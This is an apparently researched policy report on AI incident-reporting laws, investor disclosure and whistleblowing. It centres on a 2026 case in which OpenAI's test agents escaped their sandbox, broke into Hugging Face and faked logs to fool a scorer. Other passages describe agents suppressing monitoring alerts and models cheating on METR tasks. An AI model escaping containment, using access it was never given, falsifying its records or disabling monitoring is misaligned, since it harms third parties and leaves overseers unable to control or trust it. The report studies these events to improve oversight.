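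An event in the deception category need not cause harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive until someone has investigated, and that reports are supposed to supply the information for that investigation. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local.

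Chemical companies must report much weaker evidence than AI developers must. The imaginary solvent company's rat study was reportable in 2003, before anyone had shown that the solvent harmed people. The closest equivalent in AI is a test showing that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, which does not count as a critical safety incident. California would learn of the result from the public report on the model at release, or from a confidential summary if the company had assessed the risk from internal use. The law therefore allows a long disclosure lag for some of the most serious hazards.

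The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so it depends on how the developer classifies the event. General Motors had the same freedom in classifying the problem with its ignition switch.

### Why California set a narrow threshold

The governor's experts recommended that the state begin with a "tightly defined set of harms". They had found that reporting systems in other fields sometimes collected so much that officials could not pick out what mattered. A narrow definition also makes reports more consistent, and the state can widen it after seeing the first reports. Reviewing reports also costs money. The experts cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to run a mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents, although they thought the benefits would probably be far greater.

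A safety agency can receive more reports than it can handle, as the car safety agency, NHTSA, did with consumer complaints. California will hear from far fewer companies than NHTSA does, but a broad definition of a reportable incident could still produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena mention that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, Cal OES might well miss the important ones.

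This is a reason to define incidents precisely, but it doesn't explain why most of them must involve injury. Theft of a frontier model's weights is a precise legal category, and such thefts should be rare. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report thefts and losses of control even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that reveal failures of a company's safeguards. They think the state can reasonably ask for more reports because each one takes little work, and they would keep narrow definitions for disclosures that take more.

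California may find it hard to widen its definition of an incident later, because that would take a new law. The governor's experts suggested letting agencies expand the criteria themselves, but SB 53 only directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will also have to register with that office before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. California has no such register and has to work out which companies its own law covers.

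Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, modeled on the other two laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The state's emergency management agency administers it. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's shorter deadline only means that it receives reports of the same few events sooner. The shared definition doesn't cover a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

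More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Under SB 53, developers can follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES decides the federal one is at least as strict.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re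 Lucky* warns that companies may report too little because the scope of this duty is legally uncertain, and favors interpreting the duty according to its purpose.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
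| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

A company that signed the Code would therefore have to tell the EU within five days about a theft that it did not have to report to California. American officials might then learn of the theft from the EU, because the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it.

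### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why it can be riskier than public release. Companies often use versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or start training other models. Users, researchers and journalists can notice when a public model misbehaves, but they can't observe a model that only employees use.

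California's and New York's laws address internal deployment more explicitly than the others Kwon and Casper examined. Both require large developers to cover internal use in their published frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks they have assessed. They also require a review of those assessments before a developer releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

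Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could use a model for months of daily work and still describe this as testing. Models can also change a lot between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company can treat each change as too minor to disclose.

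The EU's rules have a similar weakness. A developer must report in detail on a model's abilities and test results when it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly see a high-level description of its safety procedures, plus any serious incidents. Regulators of other dangerous technologies get more information at this stage. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration their plans before testing a drug on people.

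Kwon and Casper studied the texts of the laws in the month SB 53 took effect, so they identify what developers could leave out but not whether any have done so. Because the summaries omit the underlying test data, the state would struggle to tell whether a developer had left something out.

*The California Report* called for outsiders to verify developers' claims, and people disagree about how far SB 53 provides for that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law's approach as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the reports. The law's reporting section supports their view, because it requires Cal OES to review incident reports but gives it no power to demand test results or inspect a model. The Carnegie guide also concludes that California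 will need to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the guide's contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The summaries also give developers a reason to investigate less. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page quotes the law as requiring a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or making them less rigorous, unless the law sets minimum requirements. Polinsky and Shavell analyzed the same problem in product testing, and it should be worst at a company that already suspects the results would be bad. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects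 the threat of lawsuits to discourage investigation too, and wants government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly.

SB 53 reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. But the developer decides how thorough those assessments are.

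Outside auditors could do some of the missing verification, and Arnold and Llerena think such auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an incident. But a voluntary audit does not by itself create a legal duty to report the findings.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have an older duty, which also covers AI, to publicly disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable if they mislead. Such disclosure can improve safety. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

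Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether such filings give warning of harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether either filing mentioned that type of risk:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
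|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Even when they had already disclosed that type of risk, they usually left the disclosure unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after.

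Investor disclosure covers harm to other people only when that harm threatens to cost the company money. Someone who suffers discrimination or a loss of privacy can complain or sue, so investors have some reason to care. When disinformation damages public debate, the harm is spread over millions of people and usually no one person has a claim. An incident that seriously injures a worker may also be too small to affect the value of a company as large as Amazon.

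The 50% figure probably makes the companies' disclosure look better than it was. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned that general type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. However, disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

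The study leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Listed AI developers also say little about the risks that frontier AI laws target. *Unmitigated?* examined public documents beyond SEC filings and found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in its sample acknowledged the risk of discrimination, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

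Allmendinger and colleagues suggest either directly requiring companies to disclose harm to others or having public authorities impose fines large enough to make investors care. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be negligible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Investors would notice the EU's maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model, which is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

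## Did the reporting laws work when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

California's duty to report AI incidents had been in force for six months when the first major case occurred. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The state later said that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. The public learned about it anyway because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. OpenAI then chose to publish a detailed account.

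### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test; they advise that it can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
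| July 6 | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents used |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
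| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered them. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. Officials therefore first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, which could not identify the attacker.

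Each company had part of the evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It is unclear when OpenAI did so or what it told them.

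More cases came out over the following weeks. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September. That month Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. The attack on Hugging Face may have prompted companies to search their records for similar incidents, or to publish evidence they had been holding back.

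### What OpenAI knew and what it had missed

OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini (2026)). Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, but a duty to report could not have, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it noticed the break-in. OpenAI was also slow to discover how far the agents had gone. It did not add until July 28, in an update to its original announcement, that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack (OpenAI (2026)).

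OpenAI employees did see the earlier warnings. In late May a team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. In June, responders found that agents in one hacking test were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. In July they found an administrator-level compromise. There is no public sign that OpenAI told any government agency about these events before the attack. It did tell JFrog about the software flaw within a day, because security teams have a long-standing custom of reporting flaws privately to the maker, but there is no such custom for telling a government that AI agents have escaped a test.

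OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" handling the July 5 incident, although another team had seen the board in May. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

This resembles the case of the toxicologist whose report never reaches the board. Under EPA's rule for chemical companies, what the team knew in May would probably count as OpenAI's knowledge. A duty to report might also have helped OpenAI, because anyone preparing a report on the July 5 compromise would have had reason to ask whether agents had done anything like it before, and might have found the team that had seen similar behavior in May.

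### How long was the disclosure lag?

For the attack itself, the lag was one day, from July 20 to July 21. It is longer if the hazard is the more general one that OpenAI's agents could get out of their test environment:

| Starting point | Days to the July 21 announcement | Days to the August 26 report |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees forbidden internet access | About 56 | About 92 |
| June 27: responders trace an alert to a hacking test | 24 | 60 |
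| July 5: OpenAI finds the administrator-level compromise | 16 | 52 |
| July 19: an alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 2 | 38 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 1 | 37 |

The July 21 announcement described the attack but none of the earlier warnings. OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference on August 5 that the activity had begun in May, and the August 26 publications described what an internal team had seen at the time. If OpenAI privately told officials any of this before making it public, the delay in informing them was shorter than these dates suggest.

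June 27 is probably the fairest date to start counting from, because trained responders had investigated by then. A strict reading like EPA's would start the count in late May, but the team that saw one agent misbehaving that month could reasonably have taken it for a glitch. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's agents could escape 24 days after June 27, and that the company had been warned 60 days after June 27.

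Any of these lags would have been short for asbestos or PFAS, but the agents broke into Hugging Face 14 days after the June 27 alert. If California had required companies to report such escapes within its usual 15 days, a report on the June alert would have been due on July 12, the second day of the break-in, and a report on the July 5 compromise would have been due on July 20. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York will apply from 2027, both reports would have been due before the break-in, on June 30 and July 8.

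Arnold and Llerena argue that many incidents, including ones like this, could have relaxed reporting deadlines so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. Relaxed deadlines make sense for learning from an incident, but a report filed under one would have been useless as a warning here. Their other suggestion, a simple notice followed by a full report, fits these dates better.

Even a prompt notice might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 doesn't let California's emergency services office, Cal OES, inspect a model or stop a test. OpenAI knew more than any official would have learned from a short notice, but it restarted its tests two days after finding the compromise.

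### Was it a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, and three of its four categories clearly do not apply. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena break this category into three elements.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have done this by getting around their restrictions and using stolen information to pass the test, or might have used every means available without trying to hide anything.

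Evidence published in August strengthens the case that the agents used deception. According to Mission Local, they had faked parts of their activity logs. Forlini explains that they did this so the test's automated scorer wouldn't fail them for cheating. OpenAI could still argue that trying to fool a scorer is different from subverting the company's monitoring.

Second, the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. The law's wording favors this reading.

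The last element, that the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make a model potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in AI. An attack that injured nobody and cost little is also far less serious than one that kills 50 people. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is close to admitting that it revealed a greater risk, though not necessarily one as large as the law requires.

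An incident must meet all three elements, so the category is narrower than any one element alone. If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each element, and the three were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting them all.

On August 10, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The agenda listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

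Snow's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the third element. But he stated it 16 days before OpenAI and its outside investigators published their reports, so the state may not have had the evidence about faked logs.

A mandatory report would have added little, because the law requires only a short, plain statement of what happened. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that such a statement would probably leave open, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI answered all three in its voluntary report, although Forlini noted that it left out the exact prompt the agents received.

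It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have published as much if Hugging Face had not announced the attack first. There is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to disclose such failures. On July 20 it revealed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. But it had not made the events of May and June public before the attack.

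### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Almost all the agent records that the researchers read dated from July 7 or later.
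- The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised systems, or how well the company investigated and responded.
- It also did not cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern.
- OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, except a general description of the terms. The researchers wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

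The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also said they worried that their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, they said, but they stood by their conclusions.

These limits matter more for what OpenAI knew than for how the agents behaved, since the researchers had over a thousand records of the agents' behavior. The late-May observation fell outside the 18 days. The June 27 alert and the July 5 compromise fell within them, but judging OpenAI's response was out of scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

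The dates used to calculate the disclosure lag therefore come mainly from OpenAI, though it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still "an open question".

### Would the vetoed bill have covered the attack?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. The text of SB 1047 gives this claim some support. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such an incident could involve a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. It would not have had to involve deception or injure anyone.

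The attack fits both descriptions well. But OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which SB 1047 defined as mass casualties or very costly damage. The third element of California's current definition poses much the same obstacle. SB 1047 would probably have been more likely than the current law to cover the attack, but Wiener's claim is not certain.

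SB 1047's deadline might have made more difference. The reporting period would have started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the July 5 compromise counted as a critical failure of controls, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 8, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

SB 1047 would also have required companies to be able to shut down their models and to undergo annual outside audits. The shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI began stopping its tests less than six hours after the July 19 alert. Its main difficulty was noticing what the agents were doing. An auditor might have found the gaps in its monitoring beforehand, but could also have missed them, as OpenAI did.

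Governor Newsom had argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. The models in this attack were among OpenAI's most capable, so that focus would not have been a weakness here. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna wants federal regulation instead.

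### California's response

In late August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The change may be sincere, but a company that has already had to explain an incident in public also has less to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same.

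Governor Newsom issued an order and signed bills in September. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky.

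The complaint makes several allegations about what OpenAI knew and disclosed, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

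OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published detailed technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

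The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish a long report on one attack and still refuse to hand over its files on dozens of others. But they do disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own alert on July 19 came first, and Hugging Face then helped confirm the connection.

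It is hard to tell from the figure of 80 how serious the incidents were, because a loss of control during testing could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to another attack on a company. On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face, though its review was still under way.

Another event that Bonta cites looks closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack does. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This apparently happened during internal use, so the exception for tests might not apply. Incident reports to Cal OES are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI sent one about this event.

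If the allegation about the 80 incidents is accurate, the state learned of them through an investigation it opened after the attack became public. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months by then. Cal OES's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will cover only incidents the agency has reviewed, so any of the 80 that OpenAI did not report because they fell below the threshold would probably not appear in it.

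## When do employees bring a hazard to light?

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet against the rules, about eight weeks before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff often know about a hazard before anyone else, and any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist. Some of the best evidence on when they do comes from cases of financial fraud.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed small firms and weak cases, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who first exposed it. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

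Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, ahead of journalists and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) and the securities regulator (7%). These shares seem to leave out frauds that companies revealed themselves, because the paper counts 27 employee cases, which would be only 12.5% of all 216 frauds. Employees' true share could be higher, since some may have secretly tipped off journalists who then got the credit.

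Employees exposed far more fraud where they could be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are mostly available in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. A smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries, so the rewards do not seem to have led to many false claims.

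Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that after speaking up they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Congress gave corporate whistleblowers new legal protection in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. With only 27 employee cases to compare, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their sample also leaves out frauds that employees knew about but nobody exposed.

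### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System requires much less of employees. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. The reporting system's former director writes in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had the information, but according to other NASA accounts, it stayed inside United.

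Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. In return, the FAA, which does, will not fine people or suspend their licenses for breaking a rule if they meet four conditions, set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The incident did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
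- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA removes the names from each report filed with its Aviation Safety Reporting System, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The FAA is not allowed to ask who sent it. Filing a report therefore protects a pilot instead of creating the risk that whistleblowers usually take. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, up from about 400 a month in its early days.

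The number of reports cannot show whether flying is becoming more dangerous. The FAA warns that most reports are not investigated and many incidents are never reported, so the data should not generally be used to measure trends. The number of reports per year doubled from 45,603 in 2007 to 91,970 in 2016, but perhaps only because more people knew about the system or trusted it. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

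NASA cannot fix a hazard itself, so it sends alerts to organizations that can. It received 887 responses to the alerts it issued from 2007 to 2016. In 21% of the responses, the organization said it had acted because of the alert, and in another 12% it said it had started to. Organizations disputed the facts in 21% of the responses.

Confidential reports can also reach an agency that fails to use them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told Congress that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. They filed these through one airline reporting program,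 separate from NASA's.

Radar data showed that helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. The two counts do not cover exactly the same events, but pilots appear to have reported only a fraction of the close calls. The FAA had both the pilots' reports and the radar data, but its reviewers mostly checked whether each flight had broken a rule. Before the collision, nobody used the radar data to track how often aircraft came too close.

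Air traffic controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but senior officials rejected the idea. An investigator said that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The FAA was both the regulator and the controllers' employer, so it had its own reasons to avoid bad news.

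It would be harder to keep reports anonymous in a similar system for AI developers. Connell estimated that more than a million people in US aviation could file a report, so one without names could have come from almost any crew. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a useful description of how an agent escaped its test might identify the team that ran it.

### Two leaks from Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September. One internal slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen also gave documents to Congress and to the securities regulator, arguing that Facebook had misled investors.

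Facebook replied that the slide referred to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues its survey covered, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That was a reasonable objection to the headline figure. Outsiders could debate the figure because they had now seen the research, about two years after Facebook had.

The second leak came on August 14, 2025, when Reuters published parts of Meta's rules for staff on what its AI chatbots could say. The document ran to more than 200 pages and allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not say who had supplied the document.

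| Leak | Official response | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram research (September 14, 2021) | Haugen testifies to a Senate subcommittee | 21 days |
| | State attorneys general announce an investigation | 65 days |
| | States sue Meta | 25 months |
| | Meta settles with states | Nearly 5 years |
| Chatbot rules (August 14, 2025) | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | 1 day |
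| | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies | 28 days |

The FTC used its power to demand information without alleging that a company has broken the law (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). It asked companies that offer companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about the chatbots' features, intended audiences and harms. The leak was probably not the only reason for the inquiry, since parents had already sued chatbot companies over harm to their children.

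Officials quickly opened inquiries after both leaks, but inquiries are not binding rules. California enacted a law on companion chatbots 60 days after the Reuters story, but a legislator had introduced the bill more than six months before the story ran. The FDA had also been considering tobacco regulation before the 1994 leak.

The chatbot rules were unusually strong evidence because they were company policy that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. Nobody needed to establish what executives knew or wait for a scientific study before asking why the company had allowed such conversations. Haugen's slides, by contrast, contained survey results that researchers could interpret in different ways.

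### What AI employees risk by speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

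In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

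Earlier technology whistleblowers also risked being sued for breaking confidentiality agreements. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first to take that risk, when he revealed how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles.

Retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other staff from speaking up, whether or not the firing was retaliation, because outsiders can rarely establish why a company fired someone.

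### What the new laws protect

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended clear protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 included some. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists, so it would not protect someone who gave documents to a newspaper, as Haugen did.

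The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Safety staff are not always the first to see a strange result, though they may be the best judges of whether it matters. Dyck and colleagues found that employees tend to come across fraud during their normal work.

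The clause may not have covered the OpenAI team that saw agents using the internet in May 2026. SB 53 would not have protected the team's members if risk assessment was not part of their job. Even a safety specialist would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a few agents breaking the rules pointed to a danger large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but it is unclear which law the agents' behavior would have broken.

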